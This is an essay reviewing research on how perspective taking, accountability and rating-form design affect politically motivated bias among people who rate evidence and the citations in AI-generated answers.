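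Expecting contact can also make people adjust what they say to suit the other person. In *The effects of perspective taking primes*, some participants saw an experimenter wearing a T-shirt with an anti-racist slogan, and others saw an experimenter wearing a plain one. Perspective taking had no overall effect on how egalitarian people said they were, but its effect depended slightly on the T-shirt (*p* = 0.048). This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the concern that perspective takers may move towards what they think the other person believes.

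A more recent trial had a positive result without a meeting. In *Taking and getting perspectives on controversial topics*, 409 people read a social media post about eating meat that contradicted their own view. Those who had to adopt the opposing stance learned more and changed their attitudes more than those who did not. Other participants read personal stories, which made their arguments more tentative but had limited effects on learning. The results may differ from those of the 2019 experiments because these people had just read an opposing argument, whereas the earlier participants had to invent one. This is a guess, since the topics and tasks also differed.

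### Reading an opposing view and imagining its holder

Muradova and Arceneaux separated the effect of imagining an opponent's perspective from that of reading what the opponent thinks. They surveyed 2,014 people in the United Kingdom in 2019 and randomly assigned them to three groups. Two groups read about Sarah, an invented woman who disagreed with them about universal basic income and gave a reason. One of these groups then imagined Sarah's thoughts and feelings and wrote them down. The third group only wrote about their last weekend.

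Imagining Sarah's thoughts and feelings increased sympathy for her by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with only reading about her. It also made people's explanations of their own position more complex, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers take complexity as a sign that someone has considered several viewpoints. They measured it with software that counts types of words, such as those expressing certainty or doubt. The explanations averaged only 24 words, so the score is a rough measure of people's reasoning.

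Imagining Sarah, however, changed attitudes little more than reading about her did. Compared with the weekend group, the share of people who moved towards her position was 6.4 percentage points higher among those who only read about her and 6.6 points higher among those who also imagined her. People who gave more complex explanations were no more likely to change their minds, and the exercise did not make explanations more complex on a second issue, assisted dying.

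Raters who have just read an uncongenial study are in much the same position as the group that only read about Sarah. They have already seen the opposing case, so imagining its supporters may make them more sympathetic or more thoughtful without changing their conclusion. The lack of transfer also makes it less likely that one exercise at the start of a session will improve ratings on many topics.

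Much of Muradova's other work concerns groups. Muradova (2020), in *Seeing the Other Side*, proposes that perspective taking links group deliberation to more reflective judgement. Muradova (2025), in *Empathy and Political Reasoning*, draws on data from Belgium, Chile, Ireland and the United Kingdom and argues that deliberative institutions can evoke empathy for the other side. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, a rater working alone has to imagine opponents instead of hearing them speak for themselves.

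### How well people know what others think

Imagining another person's perspective helps only if the result is reasonably accurate. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether trying to take someone's perspective improves accuracy. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, spot lies and fake smiles, or predict the preferences of strangers and romantic partners. Some of them first tried to take the other person's perspective. In the pooled results, this slightly reduced accuracy (*d* = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.32 to −0.13), although about two thirds of the 336 people in a separate survey expected it to help.

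The final experiment compared taking a partner's perspective with asking the partner for it. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and others first spent five minutes asking their partner about the questions.

| Preparation | Average error in points | Exact answers out of 20 | Exact answers they expected |
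|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about every question | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Imagining the partner's day increased the average error (*d* = 0.68), although the drop in exact answers could be due to chance. Asking the partner roughly halved the error. Participants who could ask about only half the questions became more accurate only on those questions. Participants had little idea how much asking had helped, since their confidence barely differed between groups.

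The control participants in these experiments were also trying to work out what someone else thought, so the results show that an instruction to take another's perspective adds little to that effort. They don't show how the instruction affects people who would otherwise not think about the other side at all, as may be true of many raters.

People also seem to know the standard arguments in public controversies quite well. For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 1,200 people in the United Kingdom from opposite sides of debates about veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. Half of them wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. A vegan, for example, passed the test if non-vegans agreed with the vegan's reasons for not being vegan at least as much as with reasons from real non-vegans. The researchers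 found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics.

People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. But nobody assigned them to understand the other side, so open-minded people may have been better at the task. The finding does suggest that asking raters for an opponent's reasons is feasible on a familiar topic. Someone who can explain why people voted for Brexit may still have no idea how an economist on the other side would criticise a particular trade study. On technical points, raters would probably learn more from an opponent's actual criticism than from trying to imagine one.

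### The missing test on ratings of evidence

The study closest to testing the outsider instruction measured intellectual humility, the ability to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge. In *The Effects of Perspective Taking on Intellectual Humility*, Kotsogiannis, Spentza and Nega (2024) asked 174 people on a college campus to imagine a situation, such as a betrayal by a friend, from either their own or another person's perspective. Those who took another person's perspective then scored higher on humility (*d* of about 0.46), but they had also scored somewhat higher beforehand. Comparing the changes in the two groups gives a *d* of only about 0.24.

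The researchers also tested confirmation bias, but only before the perspective-taking exercise, so the experiment can't show whether the exercise reduced it. Humility and confirmation bias were unrelated in their data, so an instruction that makes raters humbler would not necessarily make them less biased.

Mock jurors are more like raters, because they weigh evidence before reaching a verdict. The experiments in *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* included instructions to take the defendant's perspective, and in some cases these had no detectable effects. The researchers suggest that the trial may have been too long for an instruction at the start to matter, and recommend testing repeated prompts. A rater who grades sources for several hours might also forget an opening instruction. But raters would be rating evidence instead of reaching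 a verdict, and they would take the perspective of someone with an opposing view of a study instead of a defendant's.

In *Social Perspective-Taking as a Catalyst*, 557 people judged a message that contradicted their opinion, but the perspective-taker was the message's supposed writer, a schoolteacher, rather than the people judging it. When the teacher began by acknowledging readers' likely reasons, readers rated the message 1.27 points fairer on a five-point scale. Acknowledging their good intentions added only 0.51 points, and neither opening reliably changed their opinions. The higher fairness ratings do not necessarily mean that readers became less biased, because a message that includes both sides' reasons is more balanced.

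Other studies measured attitudes to social groups. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* reports research on views of American Indians in a museum and a laboratory, and its title gives the main result. In *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion*, a traditional exercise in imagining life as a transgender person did little to increase support for transgender rights. Even if such exercises clearly improved attitudes, that would not show that people had become fairer judges of studies, since someone can feel warmly towards a group and still dismiss the research its members cite.

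For now, the choice of instruction has to rely on this indirect evidence. There is little reason to ask raters to imagine an opponent's feelings, and some reason to fear that doing so would make the opponent's arguments less persuasive. Asking raters why an opponent would trust or doubt a particular study is more promising, especially if they can read a real opponent's criticism first. The outsider instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it resembles the request to be fair and unbiased, which worked less well in the 1984 study than the instruction to consider the opposite.

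## Making raters answerable for their judgments

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. An organisation can create it by telling raters that a reviewer will ask them to explain their scores. Raters who expect such questions may become more self-critical, say what they think the reviewer wants to hear, or defend themselves harder. Their response seems to depend on what they know about the reviewer and whether they have already taken a side. In the closest test on evidence, conducted in Denmark, having to justify an evaluation seemed to reduce bias among ordinary citizens but increase it among elected politicians.

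### Conformity, self-criticism and defence

In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a model of how people cope with accountability. It assumes that people like to make up their minds with little effort. If they know what their audience thinks and have no earlier position to protect, the easiest course is to adopt the audience's view. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they try to anticipate the objections critics might raise, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. Once people have committed to a position, they don't want to seem to lack conviction, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons why they are right, which he calls defensive bolstering.

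Suppose a rater will have to explain to a reviewer the score they give a study of the death penalty. If the rater knows that the reviewer opposes executions, they may give a study that found deterrence a lower score than it deserves. A rater who does not know the reviewer's views has more reason to consider what either side would criticise. But a rater who has already entered the score may look only for arguments to support it.

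In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the model by asking 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some believed that nobody could trace their answers. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about that participant's views, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or conservative. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts on each issue before or after stating their attitudes.

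Two coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how far a person recognises different sides of an issue and connects them. Someone who called capital punishment barbaric and could not understand why others disagreed scored 1. Someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. In the table, attitudes also run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

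| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, attitudes stated first | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, attitudes stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who expected to talk with someone whose views they didn't know had the most complex thoughts (*d* of about 0.88 compared with people who expected no conversation, calculated from the published test statistic). Among people who stated their attitudes first, expecting the same conversation made thoughts simpler (*d* of about 0.77). Both groups had learned about the conversation before they took a position, so advance notice made people self-critical only if they also thought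 the issue through before committing themselves. By this logic, raters should write down their reasons before they enter a score.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to shift towards a known audience's views almost automatically, but this happened only when people had written down their thoughts first. They concluded that these participants had tried to understand their future partner's politics and had partly persuaded themselves to agree. Committing to an attitude had little effect on its own. People who stated their attitudes first but expected no conversation had thoughts about as complex as those of people who wrote their thoughts first.

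The experiment supports the model's main predictions, but participants thought about policies and did not judge any evidence. It also measured the complexity of their thinking, and a complex argument can still be wrong. Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, well below the 3 given for simply stating two opposing considerations.

Professionals also conform. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which staff from several agencies had to decide which information to emphasise. The paper reports that accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could also lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. Raters who know their manager's position on a claim face a similar temptation.

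### When accountability helps

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that only some forms of it encourage self-critical thinking. People are most likely to think this way if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, want accuracy, and care more about how people reached their judgement than what they concluded. People should also think the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.

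In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, the journalist Julie Beck quotes the review on audiences that people consider illegitimate. People who sense that such an audience wants to influence their beliefs may assert their own views more strongly or lose interest in the task. A rater who suspects that reviewers want to enforce a political line could react either way. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that useful ones need careful design.

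Most of the evidence behind these conditions concerns errors that people make even when they don't care about the answer. In Tetlock's experiments during the 1980s, accountability made people less attached to their first impressions and less overconfident when predicting someone's answers to a personality test. It also made them less likely to ignore situational pressures when explaining someone's behaviour. More careful thought should correct such errors, because they come only from haste. But a rater who wants a study to be bad could use the extra thought to find more faults in it.

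### Answering for the process or for the result

People can be accountable for how they reach a judgment or for whether it turns out to be right. Under process accountability, a reviewer would ask a rater to explain which features of a study led to the score. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer would only compare the score with a known answer.

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability, but later evidence is less one-sided. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments with a reported 1,080 participants, found that the two kinds of accountability led to about equally good performance on average. The standardised difference was −0.09, slightly in favour of outcome accountability (95 per cent interval −0.21 to 0.03).

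The results behind that average vary widely, and chance accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between experiments. The reviewers therefore separated simple tasks from complex ones. In the six experiments with complex tasks, outcome accountability improved performance more than process accountability did, by 0.48 standard deviations (interval 0.33 to 0.62). In the three with simple tasks, process accountability was better by 0.96 standard deviations (interval 0.72 to 1.20).

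These subgroup results are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. Results still varied widely among the experiments within each group, and only three experiments involved simple tasks. The paper also seems to contain a copying error. Its table lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for a forecasting tournament and an unrelated computer simulation, and the participants it lists add up to 1,362 rather than 1,080. If the calculation also used the wrong numbers, it gave the simulation too much weight.

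De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, suggest why the type of task might matter. In three experiments, people learned to predict an outcome from several cues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the outcome, but not when the importance of one cue depended on another. The researchers think having to explain a judgement improves step-by-step analysis but does not help people who judge a case by its resemblance to earlier ones.

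Rating evidence can involve either simple or harder judgements. A checklist that gives one point for random assignment and another for a large sample only requires addition. The judgement is closer to the harder kind when the rater weighs features in combination. For example, a small sample matters less when the effect is enormous, and a missing control group matters less when the outcome would almost never occur by itself.

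The tournament is the largest of the pooled experiments. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had 1,850 people spend about ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone took the same 90-minute training course, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to a form of accountability. One group answered only for the accuracy of their forecasts. A second answered for the quality of their reasoning, which the researchers scored partly from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations and partly from habits such as updating forecasts often. A hybrid group answered equally for both.

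The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible outcomes:

$$B = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the forecaster gave outcome $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if not. Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. Lower scores are better.

When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group corresponds to a *d* of 0.23. The difference between individual forecasters in these two groups was smaller, at 0.018 points, and a second measure of accuracy showed no reliable difference between them. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group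 were more accurate on later ones.

Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters with no accountability did much worse than a group accountable for outcomes (0.411 against 0.282, *d* = 0.49). This evidence is weaker because the unaccountable forecasters were not randomly assigned to their group and had no training. The lack of training probably explains little of the difference, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones.

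Process accountability made people's explanations more persuasive. Readers revised their forecasts after 10.6 per cent of the comments they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2 per cent of those from the outcome group. The revisions improved accuracy by similar amounts in both cases. Comments that raters write for a reviewer might therefore help colleagues even if they don't improve the writer's own scores.

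Forecasters in the outcome group received results they could learn from about three times a month, but raters seldom get such feedback. Holding raters accountable for outcomes would therefore require test items with known answers, as paying them for accuracy does.

Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that process accountability can turn into a ritual in which people try to look rigorous, and that outcome accountability encourages people to manipulate the measure. For example, division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they adjusted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Raters judged by their agreement with colleagues might similarly learn to predict their colleagues' scores.

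Accountability may also change how strict people are without improving their discernment. Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are developing nuclear weapons. An analyst who expects blame mainly for missing a real threat will raise more false alarms than one who expects blame for raising them. If reviewers question only generous scores, raters will probably become harsher towards good and bad studies alike.

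### Irrelevant information

Even when accountability makes people think harder, their judgements can get worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student named Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants learned only this, while others also read that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a second task, participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be abusing a child, with or without irrelevant details. In an earlier test, at least 80 per cent of students had judged each irrelevant detail to be of no value for the prediction.

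Half of the participants expected to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview. The table shows how far each group's predictions were, on average, from a neutral answer (an average grade or an average likelihood of abuse).

| Task and accountability | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant details added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, no interview | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Grades, interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
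| Patient, no interview | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Patient, interview expected | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

People who expected an interview almost stopped using the relevant facts when irrelevant ones were added. Simple caution does not explain this, because when the added facts were relevant and pointed the same way, these people made more extreme predictions than the other participants. They seem to have tried to use everything they were given. One decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

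Each average in the table comes from only 20 people, though the same pattern appeared in both tasks. Participants may also have assumed the experimenters included the details for a reason, even though the instructions allowed them to ignore the information. Raters could easily make the same assumption about anything beside a study on a form.

Raters who expect to be questioned about their scores might likewise treat a study's length or an author's job title as significant. Their scores would then move closer together, which can shrink the congeniality gap without making anyone fairer, as can also happen when raters merely become less certain.

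### The Danish experiment

Before 2020, researchers had rarely tested how accountability affects politically motivated judgements of information. Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, did so with a task that has a correct answer. In 2014 they invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take an online survey, and 889 did. In 2016 they ran the same experiment with 2,109 members of the public.

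Participants first said how strongly they preferred public or private provision of services. They then saw a table about two suppliers of care for the elderly and decided which had performed better. The table gave absolute numbers, so participants had to work out that 83.0 per cent of users were satisfied with one supplier and 74.7 per cent with the other. Some participants saw the neutral labels "supplier A" and "supplier B", while others saw one supplier labelled as municipal and the other as private. The researchers randomly varied which supplier had the better figures.

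When the labels were "municipal" and "private", both councillors and citizens were much more likely to answer correctly if the figures suited their views on privatisation. With neutral labels, there was no such strong link between attitudes and answers. The arithmetic was the same in every version, so reasonable doubt about a surprising study does not easily explain the difference.

Two further groups learned in advance that they would have to write an argument for their choice. The argument had to be suitable for a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. While they looked at the table, participants could also see a question asking what they would emphasise to persuade that person. These are the chances of a correct answer that the researchers estimated for people at the two ends of the attitude scale:

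| Participants | Figures most uncongenial | Figures most congenial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Citizens, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |

Without a justification requirement, citizens with the strongest reason to dislike the figures were right less often than the 50% expected from guessing. With the requirement, they were right close to 50% of the time. Councillors in the same position went from slightly above 50% without the requirement to slightly below it with the requirement.

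These percentages come from a logistic regression, which models the chance $P$ of a correct answer as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1C + b_2J + b_3CJ$$

$C$ runs from 0 for the least congenial figures to 1 for the most congenial, and $J$ is 1 for people who had to justify their answer and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient $b_3$ measures how much having to justify an answer changed the influence of attitudes, so it should be negative if accountability reduces bias.

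Among 1,245 citizens, $b_3$ was −0.72 (standard error 0.43, 95 per cent interval about −1.56 to 0.12), so the true effect could be a large reduction in bias or none at all (*p* = 0.09). This analysis excluded citizens who failed an attention check, and including them further weakens the evidence for a benefit. Among 578 councillors, $b_3$ was 1.44 (standard error 0.70, 95 per cent interval about 0.07 to 2.81). This increase in bias is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

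The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for an effect in either group alone. The two coefficients differ by 2.16, more than two and a half times the standard error of about 0.82. The difference remained significant when Christensen and Moynihan adjusted for age, gender and education, and whether or not they included the inattentive citizens.

The requirement also made attentive citizens somewhat more likely to answer correctly overall. For someone in the middle of the attitude scale, the published coefficients imply an increase from about 60 to 66 per cent. Citizens' attitudes therefore seem to have influenced their answers less because they read the table better, rather than because they became generally reluctant to give a clear answer. Councillors' overall accuracy hardly changed.

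Lack of effort does not explain the councillors' result. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors and 1,063 citizens, people compared two schools by opening boxes of information on a screen. Those who had to justify their answer opened no more boxes than the others but spent longer looking at them. The average time rose from 24.3 to 29.3 seconds among councillors and from 14.4 to 16.5 seconds among citizens, although the increase for citizens narrowly missed statistical significance. Councillors seem to have used the extra time partly to build a case.

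Under Tetlock's model, a demand for reasons prompts politicians to defend what they already think, because they have publicly committed to positions and voters may punish them for changing their minds. In line with this, the requirement clearly increased bias among councillors with at least five years in office ($b_3$ = 2.04) but not among those elected the year before (0.68). However, the difference between those two estimates could easily be due to chance. Christensen and Moynihan also considered whether politicians respond differently simply because they are more interested in politics. This seems unlikely, because the citizens with the most interest in politics benefited most from the requirement.

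When experienced councillors defended themselves in writing, they tended to cite the figures if the figures suited them. Otherwise, they more often appealed to other considerations, such as fairness or the likely training of the staff. A rater can do much the same by praising the sample size of a study whose findings they like and asking about the funding of one whose findings they dislike. Each comment might be reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who reads one explanation at a time could miss the double standard.

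The instructions did not create the kind of audience Lerner and Tetlock recommend. Participants knew that the imagined person would disagree with whichever answer they gave, so they couldn't conform to that person's view, and the question encouraged them to persuade that person rather than examine their own reasoning. Imagining an opponent is also a form of perspective taking, so citizens may have benefited from that, from expecting to give reasons, or from both. An instruction to explain a score to a neutral reviewer might work better for politicians, but this experiment did not test one.

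Whether raters would respond more like the citizens or the councillors probably depends on their role. Christensen and Moynihan cite research in which judges and lawyers seemed less biased than the public when assessing legal information, perhaps because they are professionally expected to set their politics aside. A fact-checker with no public position on a claim has less to defend than a campaigner who has argued about it for years. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook also asked ordinary Americans for reasons, and their instruction reduced the influence of party endorsements.

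Accountability can improve politicians' behaviour in other circumstances. Christensen and Moynihan mention a 2015 American experiment in which state legislators received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. They were later less likely to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers. Their audience cared about accuracy and could check what they said, whereas the Danish councillors had only to persuade an imaginary opponent.

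### A field experiment with managers

The Danish participants judged invented figures in an online survey and faced no consequences. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) describes a much larger test of accountability, though on a different problem, at a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. In their preregistered analyses, the researchers found no evidence that the intervention narrowed the ratings gap between white employees and racial minorities.

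Axt and To describe earlier laboratory experiments in which students who expected to justify their decisions showed less favouritism towards their own group when distributing hypothetical rewards, and accountability reduced bias against a Hispanic student accused of assault. The researchers who ran the 2026 trial also tested wording similar to the company's in an online experiment, where this wording did change people's decisions. They think that neither a small sample nor inattentive managers explains the result at the company.

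The most relevant finding for anyone writing rater instructions is that an accountability message can work in a hypothetical task but have no detectable effect on ratings that people give as part of their job. This is a reason for caution about the Danish citizens' improvement, which was uncertain even in an online survey.

The trial provides less evidence about whether accountability would narrow a congeniality gap. A racial gap in performance ratings can have several causes, including biased managers and unequal opportunities to do well, so it could persist even if managers became fairer. A congeniality gap between studies of equal quality is easier to interpret.

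The motives may also differ, since a manager can underrate a minority employee without wanting any particular conclusion, whereas motivated evaluation depends on wanting one. Managers may also have formed opinions of their staff over many months, so a message at evaluation time could come too late to meet Lerner and Tetlock's condition that people learn they are accountable before they form a view. Raters who open an unfamiliar study have not yet judged it, although they may have a firm opinion on its subject.

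The wording of an accountability message may also determine whether raters overcorrect. In an experiment on screening job applicants, *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* compared identity-blind accountability, which ignores applicants' race and sex, with identity-conscious accountability, which considers them. Participants treated women and black applicants much like equally qualified white men in all six comparisons under the identity-blind version, but significantly favoured them in five of the six under the identity-conscious version. Raters who expect to answer for how fairly they treat each side of a dispute might likewise favour studies they dislike. Asking them to justify their judgement of each study's quality, without mentioning sides, would carry less of that risk.

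## Building the remedies into rater instructions and rating forms

Organisations that collect ratings already try to keep raters' opinions out of them. Some tell raters to set their opinions aside. This resembles the instruction to be fair, which worked less well in a 1984 study than the instruction to consider the opposite. Others ask raters to judge only whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. This leaves less room for opinion but doesn't cover the quality of the study. A form can include a separate question about quality and hide the study's result until the rater has answered it. Much of the evidence on designing such forms comes from other tasks, such as reading tables of emissions or rating people who work in customers' homes.

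### What organisations tell raters now

Google has one of the largest rating programmes. Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) reports that about 16,000 contract workers score its search results after studying a manual, now 182 pages long, and taking a test on it. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), tells raters not to base their ratings on their own opinions, preferences, religion or politics. Google added this rule in an earlier revision, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds*.

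Google also tells raters to apply the cultural standards of the region they represent and to imagine being someone very interested in the page's topic. Both are forms of perspective taking, and they make sense for judging whether a page will satisfy the people who search for it. They are less suitable for judging contested evidence, because most people in a region may share the same bias. A rater applying the standards of a region where nearly everyone supports the death penalty might mark down a sound study that found no deterrent effect.

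Google's raters don't judge whether a page's claims are well supported separately from whether they are true. They give each page a single quality score based on the effort and skill behind the page, its accuracy and the website's reputation. On topics such as health and finance, they also consider whether the page agrees with expert consensus. Google explains that these considerations overlap, so a factual error also reduces trust in the page. This may work well for search results, but it gives a rater who dislikes a page's conclusion several possible reasons to lower its score.

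Meta asks an even broader question about community notes, which users write to add context to posts. Meta's *Community Notes* says contributors must rate a note as helpful or not helpful, and can add reasons such as its relevance or neutral language. Each contributor decides what "helpful" means.

Researchers who check the citations in AI answers usually ask a narrower question. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports a human audit of four AI search engines. The audit measured how many statements were fully supported by their citations, and how many citations supported the statement they accompanied.

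More recent guidelines state explicitly what the question covers. *VetScore* (2026), which deals with AI answers to veterinary questions, required annotators to answer "no" when a claim was true but the cited excerpts did not support it, and "yes" when the excerpts supported the claim, even if the annotators suspected that the source was wrong. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) likewise required annotators to ignore outside knowledge and use only the passage on the screen. Annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) did not need to open any links.

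*DeepFact* (2026) uses a different rule because it is designed to find factual errors in AI-written research reports. Annotators mark a sentence as contradictory if a reliable source refutes any claim in it and no equally strong source supports that claim. They must therefore decide which sources are reliable, which gives them more opportunity to favour a conclusion they like.

### Separating support from quality

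Suppose an AI system answers that the death penalty makes murder more common. It cites the invented study from the first section, which found more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. A supporter of the death penalty may think the claim is false and the study is poor, but neither belief is relevant to whether the passage supports the claim. If supporters and opponents still answered that question differently, they could not easily defend the difference as reasonable doubt about a surprising result.

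Raters have some discretion even in judging whether a source supports a claim. The rules for *VetScore* allow annotators to accept a claim that they can reasonably infer from the excerpts, and a rater may find an inference more reasonable when they like its conclusion. The stricter rules for *MedCite* (2025), on AI answers to medical questions, count a statement as fully supported only if the citation directly addresses all of the statement's key terms and concepts. This leaves less room for wishful reading, but it may also lead raters to reject fair paraphrases.

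Unclear claims make motivated evaluation worse because they let raters choose the reading that suits them. In a follow-up study for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers marked a claim as fully supported only if the citations supported every aspect of it. They agreed with an AI judge on 69 per cent of claims. Excluding one AI system's claims, many of which were hard to interpret, raised agreement to 75 per cent. Agreement with an AI judge does not prove that a rating is correct, and the study did not measure motivated evaluation. Still, it would be sensible to split or clarify vague claims before anyone rates them.

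A badly designed study can fully support a claim in this narrow sense by stating the same conclusion, so the form needs a second question about quality. Soprano (2023) also favours separate questions. In *In Crowd Veritas*, a thesis based on thousands of truthfulness judgements by non-experts, Soprano found that judgements of several aspects of truthfulness were easier to interpret than a single overall score.

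Raters also need to know which faults to look for. The annotators for *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), who compared claims with experimental results, had a list that included treating an association as a cause, generalising beyond what the study tested, and ignoring important negative results. The AI system's claim about the death penalty fails on the first, because a difference between neighbouring states does not show that executions caused it.

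### How extra work and AI suggestions affect annotators

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several features of a rating form on 2,784 Americans recruited through a platform for paid online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

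Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other participants did, so they accepted more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent without the extra field).

The form for *DeepFact* has a similar imbalance, since annotators choose an error category only when they mark a claim as unsupported. If raters respond as they did in the emissions task, some will call a weak source supportive to avoid the extra work. Raters who dislike a conclusion may do this less often, because they have a motive to do the work and reject the source. This is an inference from a task in which nobody cared about the answer, but an organisation can easily avoid the problem by requiring the same follow-up for every answer.

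Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer of the planted errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. So attitudes can affect answers even in a task with clear rules and a known solution.

Annotators for *Relevant Is Not Warranted* see suggested answers before giving their own. For contested claims, it would be safer to hide any AI verdict and other people's scores until the rater has entered a score. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the Cognitive-Biases-in-Crowdsourcing Checklist*, advise task designers to consider whether the task reveals how others have judged an item and whether annotators might be swayed by how much they like the item.

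Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but the offer had no meaningful effect. Payment did narrow the partisan gap in the experiments by Rathje and by Stein, but participants there wanted to reach a particular answer. In the emissions task, participants seem to have made errors mostly because the task was difficult. They caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes in the figures, such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules. A bonus or a reminder is similarly unlikely to help a rater who does not know why it matters whether two states are comparable.

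### Recording raters' own views

An organisation could identify congenial evidence by asking for the rater's view of the claim on the rating form, but the question might remind raters which side they are on just before they judge the study. Beck and colleagues avoided a similar problem by surveying attitudes to AI a week before the task and presenting the survey and the task as unrelated. Only 39 per cent of the people they surveyed did the task, but an organisation with regular raters could ask for their views on common topics when it recruits them.

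Views on file could also help an organisation deal with bias that remains. In the same workshop volume as the checklist, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro argue for measuring bias and disclosing it instead of always trying to remove it. For example, an organisation could give each source to one rater who favours the claim and one who opposes it. If $q$ is the score an unbiased rater would give and $g$ is each rater's congeniality gap, the average of the two scores is

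$$\frac{(q + g/2) + (q - g/2)}{2} = q$$

Averaging the ratings of two raters from opposing camps cancels out their biases only if the biases are equally large. In Guess and Coppock's rerun of the capital punishment experiment, the two camps' biases were similar in size, so averaging would have removed most of the bias. Averaging doesn't make either rater fairer or remove biases that both camps share, and it requires two ratings of every source.

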